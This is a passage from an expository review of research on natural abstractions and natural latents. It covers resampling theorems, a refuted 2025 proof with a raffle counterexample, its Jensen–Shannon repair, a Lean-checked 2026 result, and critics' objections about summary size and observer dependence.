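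T contains infinitely many bits of this information. Every person in the tree starts another endless tree of calls, and from their descendants alone we can recover at least 0.3 bits about the report they heard. People on distant branches heard nearly independent reports, and we recover information about them from separate sets of descendants, so the total grows without limit. T distinguishes between only two pure cases on a square grid, but Coquille and colleagues prove that for a broad class of models on trees at low temperature, it distinguishes between uncountably many, which they call glassy states. If we draw two states of the whole tree independently, the chance that they belong to the same pure case is zero.

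The tree satisfies every condition of the repaired theorem. Interactions are local, all the probabilities are positive, and distant parts are independent of any finite set given T. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that T is small, and in the tree it isn't. Lang and colleagues' larger blocks can't reduce T, because resampling any finite block leaves it unchanged.

A small change to the tree also shows that premise 6 fails for Bayes nets even under these conditions. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and a third person hears, with a 10 per cent error rate, whether the coins match. The third person then starts the branching calls. The coins are independent in the base distribution, and the net has no arrow between them. But T carries information about what the third person heard, so the coins are dependent given T, as they were with the lamp. The undirected version of premise 6 still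 holds because the undirected graph has to include a line between the coins.

Finite trees have no sharp boundary between the summary and the detail. In a tree with 20 generations of calls (about two million people) and a 10 per cent error rate, the sum over the last generation lasts about 880 sweeps by the lifetime formula. But the tree also contains 1,024 branches with ten generations of calls each, and the corresponding sum for each branch lasts about 71 sweeps. Smaller branches are more numerous, and their sums last for less time. With a 20 per cent error rate, the sum over the last generation lasts less than four sweeps, however large the tree.

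## Resampling only once or a few times

The Telephone Theorem and the 2022 argument both concern infinite limits, and Wentworth came to regard this as their most immediate weakness. He found that adding error terms to the old proofs gave only weak results. From 2023 onwards he studied runs that stop after a fixed number of steps, or after redrawing each part once. Results about these short runs don't require a limit and hold whether or not the system mixes, but short runs also keep information that a longer run would erase.

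### The Lightcone Theorem

*The Lightcone Theorem* (Wentworth, May 2023) concerns a run of T steps that starts from the base distribution. Each step resamples a set of parts, no two of them neighbours, conditional on the current values of their neighbours. After T steps, any groups of parts at least 2T lines apart in the graph are independent given the starting state X^0. This is exact for every T, whereas Wentworth had expected it to hold at best approximately, for large T.

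His proof freezes a ring of parts around a region and tracks how far the effects of freezing them can spread. A reader suggested a shorter argument. Each redraw uses fresh randomness, and its result can affect only neighbouring parts at the next step. After T steps, a part's value therefore depends only on X^0 and on randomness used at most T − 1 lines away. Two parts that are at least 2T − 1 lines apart, one less than the stated distance of 2T, share none of this randomness, so they are independent given X^0.

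This argument doesn't require every state to be possible, so it also covers systems like the ring of six coloured parts, where locality failed after a long run. It does require updates to happen in steps, because with the random clocks of the infinite theorem, a chance sequence of clock rings can carry an influence any distance in any length of time, although long distances are very unlikely. A sweep, which redraws every site, can take more than one step. On a square grid coloured like a chessboard, it takes two, one for the black squares and one for the white, so ten sweeps give independence at a distance of 40 lines.

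The independence holds for any starting state, but if we draw X^0 from the base distribution, the state after T steps, X^T, has the base distribution too. We can therefore treat X^0 as a *latent variable* for the system, meaning a variable that we add to a model to explain the parts we observe. Distant parts of the system are independent given X^0.

But X^0 is as large as the system. One reader objected that the theorem lets us ignore only information that could never have mattered, whereas a good abstraction also leaves out much that could have mattered but in practice doesn't. Wentworth agreed that the independence is obvious once you know to look for it, but replied that the run destroys much of the information in X^0, and that the next step is to keep only the information that survives. He therefore defined a summary Λ as the probability distribution of X^T given X^0.

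This works well with independent fair coins, because once a run has redrawn every coin, the starting state has no effect on the result and Λ contains nothing. With dependent parts, an exact summary may never shrink. If we update the coin and its noisy record alternately, almost no information about the starting record is left after ten updates. But even after a million updates, the chance of heads still depends slightly on whether that record was heads or tails, so Λ must include a full bit to distinguish the two.

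Wentworth acknowledged that Λ is the smallest summary only among exact ones, and he left approximation as an open problem. One idea was to rank quantities by how slowly the sampler erases them, which is similar to ranking them by lifetime. He found that this works badly with information measures, because the logarithms become very large when probabilities are close to zero.

Another idea was to divide most of the system into large blocks with gaps of at least 2T between them. On a square grid with T = 10, blocks of 1,000 by 1,000 sites can meet this condition and still cover 96 per cent of the sites. The blocks are independent given X^0, so their log-probabilities add up, and a physicist might use the sum as an approximation for the whole grid. Wentworth called this step "extremely sketchy". A reader also pointed out that the choice of blocks is arbitrary, so different people might get different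 abstractions. Wentworth hoped that all reasonable choices would give nearly the same Λ when T is large, but he offered no proof.

### Natural latents

His later work sets distance aside and places conditions directly on the latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent variable Λ *natural* if it satisfies both of these:

- **Mediation:** the parts are independent of one another given Λ.
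- **Redundancy:** each part on its own determines Λ.

Their standard example is a gas at equilibrium, divided into large chunks that are far apart. We can infer the temperature from any chunk, and once we know it, the details of one chunk give us no information about the details of another. For two parts, the mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information the parts still share when we know Λ. The redundancy errors are H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains when we know only one part.

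The central theorem is that any latent Λ that mediates determines any latent Λ′ that is redundant. The proof for the exact case is short. Given Λ, the two parts are independent. But we can compute Λ′ from either part, so Λ′ must be independent of itself, and only a constant has that property. Λ′ is therefore fixed once we know Λ. In the approximate case, the chain rule for entropy gives

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂),

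so the uncertainty about Λ′ is at most the sum of the three errors.

A natural latent both mediates and is redundant, so every other mediating latent determines it, and it determines every other redundant one. It is the smallest summary that explains the dependence between the parts, and the largest that we can read from any one part. Two natural latents for the same parts determine each other, so they contain the same information. The 2022 argument gave no comparable guarantee for F.

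Exact natural latents are rare. For two parts, redundancy means that each part alone determines the latent Λ, so an exact natural latent exists only when the parts' common information equals their mutual information. In that case, it can be recovered by resampling indefinitely.

Approximate natural abstractions can involve a trade-off between how well they mediate between parts of a system and how easily they can be recovered from each part. Suppose we toss a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times, in two batches of 1,000, with every bias equally likely beforehand. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates perfectly, but neither batch determines it. The side that came up more often in the first batch is easier to recover, since the second batch leaves only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about it. But this majority side is a poor mediator, because the batches share about 3.9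 bits of information and still share 2.9 bits once we know it.

The bias comes closer to meeting a looser condition, which requires only that each part give as much information about Λ as all the parts together. The error is measured by I(Λ; other parts | Xᵢ). Wentworth and Lorell call a latent *stochastic* if it meets this condition and *deterministic* if each part fully determines it. For the bias, the error is half a bit, because a second batch halves the variance of our estimate. Longer batches make the estimate more precise, but even with a million tosses in each, the second batch still adds half a bit.

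### Redrawing every part once

*calculating natural latents via resampling*, from June 2024, tries to find a natural latent from a distribution over the parts, without guessing. It resamples every part once, each from its distribution given the *original* values of all the others. Together, the new values form a latent variable called X′.

For example, we can roll a die 1,500 times in three batches of 500. We produce the first batch of X′ by inferring the die's probabilities from the second and third batches, drawing a plausible set of probabilities from that inference, and generating 500 new rolls with them. We do the same for the other two batches. If each batch consists of the natural latent plus independent noise, resampling keeps the latent and replaces the noise.

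This procedure uses only old values, unlike a Gibbs sampler, and so changes the joint distribution. For example, if two switches agree 90 per cent of the time, they agree only 75.6 per cent of the time after each is redrawn from the other's old position. Repeating the procedure would therefore not sample from the base distribution. A single round works because X′ᵢ and the original values of the other parts have the same joint distribution as Xᵢ and those values.

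#### Why redundancy is enough

For most latent variables, we have to check mediation and redundancy separately. For X′, strong redundancy (measured by the looser condition) implies mediation. Write R for the original values of all the parts except i. By the chain rule,

I(Xᵢ; R | X′) − I(X′; R | Xᵢ) = I(Xᵢ; R) − I(X′; R).

The first term on the left is the mediation error for part i, and the second is the redundancy error. On the right, X′ contains X′ᵢ, which carries as much information about R as Xᵢ does. The right-hand side therefore can't be positive, so the mediation error is at most the redundancy error.

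X′ is also *competitively optimal*, which means that its errors can be only a limited number of times worse than those of any other latent. The post bounds the redundancy error of X′ by a weighted sum of the other latent's errors, with weights 9 and 7. If X′ has a large redundancy error, we can therefore rule out a much better latent, because at least one error of any alternative must be at least a sixteenth as large.

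This is useful for the three parity bits because it reveals a limit on latents that endless resampling did not. Redrawing any of the bits restores its old value, so X′ is the same as X. Knowing one bit leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the other two, so the redundancy error is 1 bit, and no latent for this system can have every error below 1/16 of a bit.

The proof needs at least three parts. Suppose a good natural latent exists. Any one part then contains nearly all the information that the other two share, so the other two are nearly independent given that part. We draw X′₁ from parts 2 and 3 together, but drawing it from either alone would give almost the same result. The proof uses this to show that any single original part is enough to predict X′. With only two parts, X′₁ has to come from part 2, and no third part can replace it. The post conjectured that the result also holds for two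 parts and invited readers to prove it.

#### The test with 24 measurements

They tested the construction on a normally distributed quantity Λ with variance 1 and 24 independent measurements of it, each with an error of standard deviation 0.5. The program calculated X′ from the distribution of the measurements alone. The table compares the errors of X′, in bits, with those of Λ.

| Error | Known latent Λ | X′ |
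|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 | 0.0010 |
| Strong redundancy | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Weak redundancy | 0.0304 | 0.0301 |

We can check the middle column by hand. The precision of an estimate, which is one divided by its variance, is 1 before any measurement, and each measurement adds 4. One measurement therefore gives a precision of 5, 23 give 93, and all 24 give 97. The strong redundancy error, based on one measurement against all 24, is ½ log₂(97/5) = 2.139 bits. The weak error, based on 23 against all 24, is ½ log₂(97/93) = 0.0304 bits.

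X′ closely matches the known latent. It consists of 24 new numbers, but it carries only 3.29 bits of information about the original measurements, compared with 3.30 for Λ. The remaining variation in X′ is fresh noise.

The test can't be used to check the theorem's bound, though, because the bound on the redundancy error of X′ is at least 15 bits for this system, and the error can't exceed the 3.29 bits that X′ carries. Neither latent is strongly redundant in any ordinary sense, since a single measurement provides only 1.16 of the 3.30 bits available. More accurate instruments would slightly increase the error, bringing it closer to ½ log₂ 24, or 2.29 bits. Grouping the measurements into three sets of eight reduces the error for Λ to 0.78 bits.

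When a reader asked about applying the method to a large language model, Wentworth replied that he expected people to find a candidate latent some other way and then check whether it was natural. The construction is mainly useful for showing that no better latent exists, which he called "a somewhat atypical use case", such as designing a toy environment whose natural latents are known in advance. He said he had thought of this kind of calculation as the central use until fairly recently.

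### The theorem of August 2025

Wentworth and Lorell then tried redrawing the latent variable Λ instead of the parts. Suppose two parts, X₁ and X₂, contain nearly the same information about Λ, so that I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) are both at most ε. Λ is then replaced with Λ′, drawn from the distribution of Λ given X₁ alone. X₂ adds no information about Λ′ once X₁ is known, so the first error, I(Λ′; X₂ | X₁), is exactly zero. In August 2025, they published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which contained what they believed was a proof that the second error, I(Λ′; X₁ | X₂), is at most 9ε.

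The claim is plausible because if X₁ and X₂ contain almost the same information about Λ, it should hardly matter which of them we use to redraw Λ.

Their proof had three steps.

1. Replace Λ by a latent that usually shows a blank and only occasionally shows the value of Λ. If it shows the value one time in a thousand, every error becomes a thousand times smaller and the ratios between errors stay the same. It is therefore enough to prove the theorem for very small errors.
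2. The errors are relative entropies. When two distributions are very close, their relative entropy is approximately twice the squared distance between the square roots of their probabilities.
3. Ordinary geometry applies to those distances. Three short moves, each with a squared distance of at most about ε, lead from the redrawn distribution to the one that would be perfectly redundant. The total distance is at most three times as long, so its square is at most nine times as large.

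#### The flaw

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood spent about 20 hours trying to improve the constant before they found that step 2 doesn't follow from step 1 (*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*). The approximation requires the two probabilities of each outcome to differ by a small *fraction*. Blanking makes both probabilities small but doesn't change their ratio, so an outcome that was three times as likely under one distribution as under the other still is.

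This matters because the relative entropy contains the logarithm of that ratio, which can be arbitrarily large. The distance between square roots has no such term, so it can be much smaller than the relative entropy.

Gillen and Harwood also had a numerical counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold. Wentworth and Lorell had come across similar cases and dismissed them as rounding errors. Gillen and Harwood had also suspected rounding errors, but confirmed the example with arbitrary-precision software. Within days, the four had versions in which the ratio had no upper limit.

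A simple example shows the problem. Each day, a shop holds a raffle with small probability s. A customer wins with probability 1/2 on raffle days and never wins on other days. Let X₁ be whether there was a raffle, X₂ be whether the customer won, and Λ be a copy of X₂. X₁ adds no information about Λ once we know X₂, but X₂ adds 1 bit on raffle days even if we know X₁, which averages to s bits over all days. The largest error is therefore s bits.

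Now redraw Λ from X₁. On raffle days the new value Λ′ is a fresh toss of a fair coin, and on other days it is always "no win". Suppose the customer didn't win but Λ′ is "win". This combination proves that there was a raffle, which is a great deal of information when raffles are rare. For small s, the new error is about

s × (¼ log₂(1/s) + 0.36).

The original error was s, so the factor in brackets is the ratio of the new error to the original one. It is 5.3 for raffles that happen one day in a million and 10.3 for raffles that happen one day in a trillion, and it keeps growing as s falls. The theorem assumes that every combination has positive probability, but we can give the forbidden combinations such tiny probabilities that the errors hardly change.

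Λ also mediates perfectly in this example, so the theorem still fails if we add mediation to the assumptions. Redrawing from the better part would work for a single raffle, but not in general. We could run a second, independent raffle with the roles of the two parts reversed and include both results in Λ. The redraw would then fail for one of the raffles, whichever part we chose.

#### What holds for relative entropy

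During the search for a repair, Wentworth and Lorell proved a related result, with some help from a language model. Let P be the original distribution, Q the one after redrawing Λ from X₁, S the one after redrawing it from X₂ instead, and R the one after redrawing it from X₁ and then from X₂. Writing D for relative entropy, they showed that

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

The two terms on the right are the original redundancy errors, so two redraws in a row take us no further from the original distribution than the sum of those errors. For the raffle, the left-hand side is about 0.86s and the right-hand side is s.

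The failed theorem concerned D(Q‖R), which averages over the redrawn distribution. The problem in the raffle example comes from a losing customer with Λ′ equal to "win", a combination that never occurs under P but does occur under Q. A generalization of the new inequality to arbitrary graphs failed in Lorell's numerical tests.

### Lorell's repair

On 31 October 2025, about two weeks after learning of the counterexamples, Lorell proved a version that measures errors by the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two distributions to draw a sample from. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions is the information that the sample gives about the toss, so it can't exceed 1 bit. An outcome that is extremely rare under both distributions can't contribute much to it, even if one distribution makes that outcome many times more likely than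 the other does.

Its square root is also a true distance. In particular, going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Relative entropy does not generally have this property.

Write ε₁ for the error when we redraw Λ from X₁, meaning the divergence between P and Q, and ε₂ for the error when we redraw it from X₂, meaning the divergence between P and S. After we redraw Λ from X₁, its first redundancy error is zero and the second is at most

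(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)².

The proof again bounds the distance from Q to R in three steps, going through P and S. The distance from Q to P is √ε₁, and the distance from P to S is √ε₂. Redrawing from X₂ turns P into S and Q into R. Applying the same operation to two distributions can't move them further apart, so the distance from S to R is at most √ε₁. The total is therefore at most 2√ε₁ + √ε₂, and squaring it gives the bound. The same reasoning gives a bound for mediation, with the mediation error in place of ε₂.

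If both errors start at 0.01, the second can therefore rise to 0.09. But in the raffle example, the divergence falls from about 0.31s to 0.28s, no matter how rare the raffles are.

The bound is useful for one redraw or a few, but not for an unlimited number. Suppose we redraw the latent from X₁, then from X₂, then from X₁ again. The bound on the error is 0.09 bits after the first redraw and quadruples with each later one, to 0.36 and then 1.44 bits. The error can't exceed 1 bit anyway, so the third bound doesn't limit it.

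We get a tighter bound by measuring every distance from the original distribution instead of from the previous one. Each redraw then adds at most √ε to the distance, and the error after k redraws is at most (2k + 1)²ε. If both errors start at 0.01, the bound is 0.09, 0.25, 0.49 and 0.81 after the first four redraws, and it passes 1 at the fifth. Even if both errors start at one in a million, the bound is uninformative after 500 redraws.

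These are upper limits, and the true redundancy error may well fall during a long run, though that isn't necessarily an improvement. If Λ starts as a copy of the coin and we redraw it alternately from the noisy record and the coin, it eventually carries no information about either. It is then perfectly redundant, because neither part gives any information about it, but it also explains none of the 0.53 bits that the coin and its record share. Redundancy alone can't distinguish a latent that has kept its information through resampling from one that has lost it, so any useful theorem about conserving natural latents has to cover mediation as well.

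Lorell wanted a better reason to adopt the new measure than that it made the proof work. He left open whether to change the rest of the existing theory, most of which uses relative entropy.

### From stochastic to deterministic latents

The failed theorem was one step in a larger proof. On 22 August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that whenever two parts have an approximate stochastic natural latent, they also have an approximate deterministic one. They had offered a $500 bounty for a proof that April and spent most of the next four months working on the problem themselves.

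Deterministic latents are simpler to work with. A stochastic latent may contain noise unrelated to the parts. For example, a natural latent with an unrelated coin toss attached still satisfies the stochastic conditions. With a deterministic latent, knowing either part leaves little uncertainty about Λ. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether we can then usually guess its value. We can if Λ is discrete, because if 0.01 bits of uncertainty remain, the best guess is wrong at most 0.5 per cent of the time.

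In the exact case, every stochastic natural latent consists of a label that both parts determine, possibly with added noise, so we can make it deterministic by dropping the noise. The approximate case is harder. For the two batches of tosses, we might replace the bias with the frequency of heads in the first batch, rounded so that the second batch usually gives the same value. Finer rounding leaves less dependence between the batches but makes their values differ more often. The question is whether there is always a deterministic latent whose errors are all within a fixed multiple of the stochastic latent's errors.

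The August 2025 proof first resampled Λ from one part, so that one redundancy condition held exactly. It then took a latent that kept this property and for which none of the other errors could be reduced without increasing another. The proof showed that the values of such a latent can be merged until the chosen part determines the result. The second stage needed the first to keep the errors small, and the first relied on the refuted theorem.

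Wentworth and Lorell had planned to base nearly all their later work on deterministic latents. The announcement of *Natural Latents* said this switch lost no generality, because a stochastic latent could always be converted into a deterministic one, but they later added a note that the proof had a fatal flaw. The flaw doesn't affect the paper's main theorems, which assume a deterministic latent.

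#### Evidence before a proof

Gillen and Harwood continued to believe the conjecture and looked for another way to prove it. Harwood pointed out that some deterministic latents are always available. A latent that copies X₁ mediates perfectly, and its only error is H(X₁ | X₂). A constant latent is perfectly redundant, and its only error is I(X₁; X₂). For the coin and its record with a 10 per cent error rate, copying the coin costs 0.47 bits and a constant costs 0.53. Taking the better of these options, or a copy of X₂, we can always achieve an error of at most

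min[I(X₁; X₂), H(X₁ | X₂), H(X₂ | X₁)].

They hoped to prove that no stochastic latent could do much better than this, which would have settled the conjecture, but a reader showed that one sometimes can. Suppose each part is a string of 2k random bits, where the first k bits are the same in both strings and the rest are independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but each of the three quantities above is k bits.

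Gillen and Harwood's numerical results were more encouraging. For two binary parts that are each heads half the time, they found that the best deterministic latent has a total error at most about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. When they searched over parts with three possible values, the largest reliable ratio was about 1.79, although the search program often got stuck on poor solutions.

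#### The proof of August 2026

On 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a proof. He had spent about a month using language models to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. For two parts with finitely many values, it shows that some deterministic latent Γ satisfies

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)]

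for every latent Λ, with C = 1,771. The constant is the same for all distributions, however many values the parts have.

A computer check guarantees that the proof is valid but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. One reader had already written an independent formal version of the conjecture, without AI, and derived it from Lorell's proof, which makes a mistake in the statement much less likely. Nobody has published a version in ordinary prose, and Lorell judged the existing argument too ugly to write out.

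The constant of 1,771 is too large for most practical purposes. For two binary parts, Harwood's simple latents always achieve a total error of half a bit or less, so the theorem gives a tighter bound only when the stochastic errors total less than 0.0003 bits. Later contributions reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, which raises that threshold to about 0.005 bits. A reader reported a lower limit of 1.948 for the constant, slightly above the ratios found in the earlier searches. Lorell expects the true value to be about 2 to 5.

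The theorem concerns the sum of the errors, and a stricter version that controls them separately is false. Suppose a latent shows the result of the coin one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. Compared with a constant, it reduces the mediation error by 1 per cent and adds a redundancy error of 0.0047 bits. Any deterministic latent that reduces the mediation error at all has redundancy errors of at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the latent shows the result less often.

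Another contributor has since produced a Lean proof for any number of parts, with a constant that depends on that number. The proof covers weak redundancy, strong redundancy and the cases in between.

The August 2025 theorem still fails, because the raffle example shows that redrawing a latent from one part can multiply its error without limit. The new proof therefore has to use a different method to show that a deterministic latent exists. It gives no practical way to construct one, and Lorell would still like a proof that does.

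## What this shows about natural abstraction

If a quantity survives resampling, either forever or for a very long time, we would still have to show three things before calling it a natural abstraction: that it is small, that observers with different knowledge would arrive at the same one, and that minds use it as a concept. The theorems don't fully establish any of these. Most of the debate about them has been in the comments under Wentworth's posts, and Wentworth has conceded some of the objections.

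### Is the summary small?

When Wentworth called the first part of the hypothesis "basically proven" in 2022, he added that he hadn't yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. In a comment under *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Leon Lang objected that nobody had shown that a low-dimensional summary F exists in any realistic setting. He also expected that infinite systems would often preserve an infinite amount of information, leaving little reason to hope for a small F. In their review a year later, Lang and colleagues pointed out that the claim is about low dimension, which the theorems don't address. They agree that our universe has good small summaries, but they base this on everyday examples rather than the theorems.

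Wentworth conceded the point and said he had been "a bit overexcited". He had assumed for a while that deterministic constraints, the quantities on which neighbouring blankets agree exactly, would be few in practice, because they usually are in physics. He now thought this was arguably not true in general.

Even in physics, some systems have far more conserved quantities than the handful in an ordinary gas. If a thousand identical balls run round a frictionless circular track and collide elastically, each collision only swaps two velocities. The list of velocities never changes, so the balls have a thousand conserved quantities. The branching phone calls, the frozen colourings and the children's marbles also keep large summaries under resampling.

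#### The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem

Wentworth had hoped to make the summaries manageable with a theorem about *sufficient statistics*. A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps all the information the data contain about an unknown parameter. For coin tosses, the numbers of heads and tosses are enough (Cook, 2020, *Sufficient statistic paradox*). For measurements with normally distributed errors, the mean and standard deviation are enough, however many measurements there are.

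Most distributions have no such compact summary. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which Wentworth states in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (2021), identifies the ones that do. Suppose the data are independent draws from one distribution with unknown parameters Θ. A sufficient statistic whose size stays fixed as the data grow exists if and only if the distribution has the form

P[X | Θ] = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp(f(Θ) · Σᵢ g(xᵢ)) · Πᵢ h(xᵢ).

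Statisticians call this an *exponential family*. The data and the parameters appear together only in the exponent, so the sum of the g(xᵢ) is a sufficient summary. For a coin that lands heads with probability θ, we can score heads as 1 and tails as 0. Then g(x) is x, f(θ) is log(θ/(1 − θ)), and the sum is the number of heads.

The theorem also requires that the range of possible values doesn't depend on the parameter. If a machine prints numbers chosen evenly between 0 and an unknown limit, the largest number so far is a complete summary, even though this distribution isn't an exponential family.

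In the AXRP interview, Wentworth takes the theorem as a hint that we should use exponential families everywhere if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. Statistical mechanics already uses them. These distributions are as uncertain as possible given certain averages, such as a gas's average energy. But the theorem can equally count against the hypothesis. Cook notes that exponential families are a restricted class and that modern statistics uses far richer ones, a tension that the statistician Persi Diaconis called a paradox.

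The chunks of a gear aren't independent draws, so Wentworth generalised the theorem to parts that interact over a sparse graph. Lang later proved a formal version, apart from some regularity conditions that he had still to clarify. If such a system has a low-dimensional sufficient statistic, then

P[X | Θ] = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp(f(Θ) · Σ gᵢ) · Π hᵢ · (factors for the exceptions),

where each gᵢ and hᵢ depends only on a small neighbourhood of parts. The exceptions are a limited number of factors that needn't have the exponential form.

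To apply this to resampling, Wentworth wanted to treat the long-run state as the data, the starting state as the unknown parameter, and F as the summary. This would have made computation easier. The number of entries in the full joint distribution of the patches of wood in a chair grows exponentially with the number of patches, whereas an exponential family needs only a short list of functions to add up.

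This plan required F to be low-dimensional and the long-run distribution to factorise over a sparse graph. The second requirement was premise 6 of the 2022 argument, whose proof was faulty. Lang and colleagues report that Wentworth came to regard his proof of the connection as wrong, and that he put the chance that the statement itself was wrong at 80 per cent. The repaired theorem for infinite systems restores the factorisation for undirected graphs. But the low dimension of F was always an assumption, and the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem can't justify it because that theorem already assumes a small summary exists.

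#### Soares's criticism

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found Wentworth's intuitions good but his technical results "oversold and underwhelming". He published this assessment in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023), after questioning Wentworth. Soares shared Wentworth's hopes for the subject and had worked on it himself.

One of Soares's objections was that Wentworth had conflated Θ, the information that makes distant parts independent, with G, a short summary of our observations that captures what they reveal about Θ. Wentworth had reasoned that the exponential form follows if Θ is small. Soares replied that the theorem depends on G being small, and that assuming this is close to assuming the conclusion. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems".

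A simple example shows that the gap is real. Suppose we measure a stick many times, with errors that follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces occasional enormous outliers. Θ is a single number, the length, but no exact summary of the measurements is shorter than the full sorted list, so G must contain a million numbers for a million measurements. The median is also a single number, and it works well as an approximate summary. For a large sample, it gives only about 0.15 bits less information about the length than the full list does. Exact theorems can therefore rule out a summary that would work very well in practice.

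Soares also objected that one version of Wentworth's resampling theorem needed infinitely many variables and gave no useful information about finite sets of them. Physicists often use formulas with the opposite limitation, which work for finite systems but break down at infinity. Soares asked what we could learn from the theorem about a concept such as "window", when the world contains only finitely many windows.

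The coins from the mint show that the infinite result is not the limit of the finite ones. In any finite batch with an unknown bias, endless resampling erases all information about the original flips, so F is constant. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, one coin still shares up to 0.28 bits with the others given F. With infinitely many coins, F is the bias, and the coins share no information given F.

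Wentworth later told Erik Jenner, one of Lang's co-authors, that the finite case was harder than he had expected. Wentworth's work on natural latents gives bounds for finite systems, but they compare one latent with another and don't limit the size of either.

### Whose distribution, and whose parts?

Every redraw uses the base distribution, which the 2022 argument takes as given. Lang asked where this distribution comes from. As he understood the procedure, someone measures the patches of a gear, forgets one, and predicts it from the others using their knowledge of physics. He thought the universe probably contains no real randomness, so the randomness in the redraw would reflect the observer's ignorance. Different observers would then get different abstractions, which would undermine the hope that abstractions are natural.

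Wentworth's "God's eye" remark, made in reply to a different commenter, bears on this worry. He puts the base distribution in a model of the whole world and expects that an agent inside that world can usefully measure only the world's natural abstractions. F would then not depend on what any particular agent knows. But this leaves open where a God's-eye model of a deterministic world gets its probabilities.

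When Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, pressed him on this, Wentworth answered that observers are physically limited. Many different states of a billiard table look the same to someone with a ruler, and each collision roughly doubles the error in a ball's direction. At that rate, an error of a nanometre grows to a centimetre after about 23 collisions. An instrument a thousand times more precise delays this by only ten collisions. An observer also can't record everything, because a body with relatively few atoms can't store the state of all the others.

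This is a good argument for convergence. Observers with very different instruments soon lose the same details and can still predict only quantities such as the total energy. Soares describes a similar case, in which someone tries to predict the velocity of one particle in a gas after a long time. Learning some physics improves the prediction up to a point, beyond which even a superintelligence can do no better without simulating the whole gas exactly.

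Wentworth later used the example of a gas to argue that an observer's goals make little difference either. Even someone who cares only about where one particular molecule will be has to rely on pressure, volume and temperature, because chaos destroys all the other information they could have measured. He accepted that an observer's senses affect which summaries it uses, but he expects capable agents to converge anyway because they can pick up new abstractions when they need them. For example, people can build a thermal camera to detect infrared light that they can't see.

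Chaos makes observers lose the same information, but they can still start with different uncertainty. For someone who doesn't know the bias of the minted coins, the bias survives resampling, while for someone who already knows it, nothing does. This disagreement is fairly harmless because both people can have the concept of a bias, even though only one knows its value. A larger disagreement can give them entirely different concepts.

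#### Tiny mixtures

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives an example in which a channel takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the channel works and that the output copies the input. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵.

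For Alice, a copy of the million-bit input is very nearly a natural latent. It mediates perfectly between input and output, and someone who sees only the output has about 10⁻⁹ bits of uncertainty about the copy (a million bits times 2⁻⁵⁰). For Bob, an empty latent is natural to within the same error, because the input and output almost certainly have nothing in common.

The relative entropy between the two people's distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction, so 50 bits of evidence can turn one view into the other. The mismatch gets worse in larger channels. If the channel carries n bits and each person gives the other's view a probability of 1/n², the errors are about 1/n and the relative entropy is about 2 log₂ n, but the latents differ by n bits. A small relative entropy between two people's distributions therefore doesn't guarantee that their natural latents match.

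Alice and Bob may not really have similar beliefs. They disagree about almost everything the channel does, and even the post describes their distributions as intuitively very different. The two distributions are about as far apart as possible under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Lorell later used to repair the resampling theorem. Some commenters also doubted that latents should be robust to such changes. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can make neuroscientists rethink how they divide up the brain. That commenter suggested that a sensible agent would keep a separate latent and a probability for each hypothesis about the channel.

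Redrawing each part once, as in the construction of X′, reduces the problem. Alice's redrawn latent is nearly always a copy and Bob's is nearly always fresh noise. They therefore still disagree about which values are likely, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value implies about the channel. A July 2024 addition to the post gives a bound of this kind for any two distributions. The bound's main weakness is that it grows with the number of parts, and the post calls it "kinda mediocre".

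Another remedy in the post is to assume one true distribution that both observers are trying to learn. That would restore the guarantee but also bring back the God's-eye view.

#### Where the parts come from

Observers also have to agree on the parts. Jenner objected that if each variable in Wentworth's pencil example already describes a pencil, someone must have picked out the pencils before resampling began. The choice of variables can decide what survives resampling. Two particles that are always on the same side of a point stay on that side when we resample their positions one at a time. But if we describe them by their centre of mass and their separation, as *Natural Abstractions* suggests, nothing survives. Wentworth replied that physical locality strongly favours some ways of dividing up the world, since it makes no sense to mix the states of five distant patches into one variable.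 Jenner wasn't convinced, because physicists routinely describe large numbers of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. Locality gives a reasonable way to divide a gear into chunks of metal, but not a way to pick out pencils.

### Does redrawing correspond to anything physical?

Resampling redraws the atoms in a gear one at a time while holding the rest fixed, but real atoms all move at once, according to physical laws. We can therefore learn about the physical world from resampling only if the quantities that last under redrawing also last in time. A quantity can last longer under redrawing than it does in time, or the reverse. For example, the speed of a gear might last 10¹⁸ sweeps in a calculation but only a minute in a workshop with friction.

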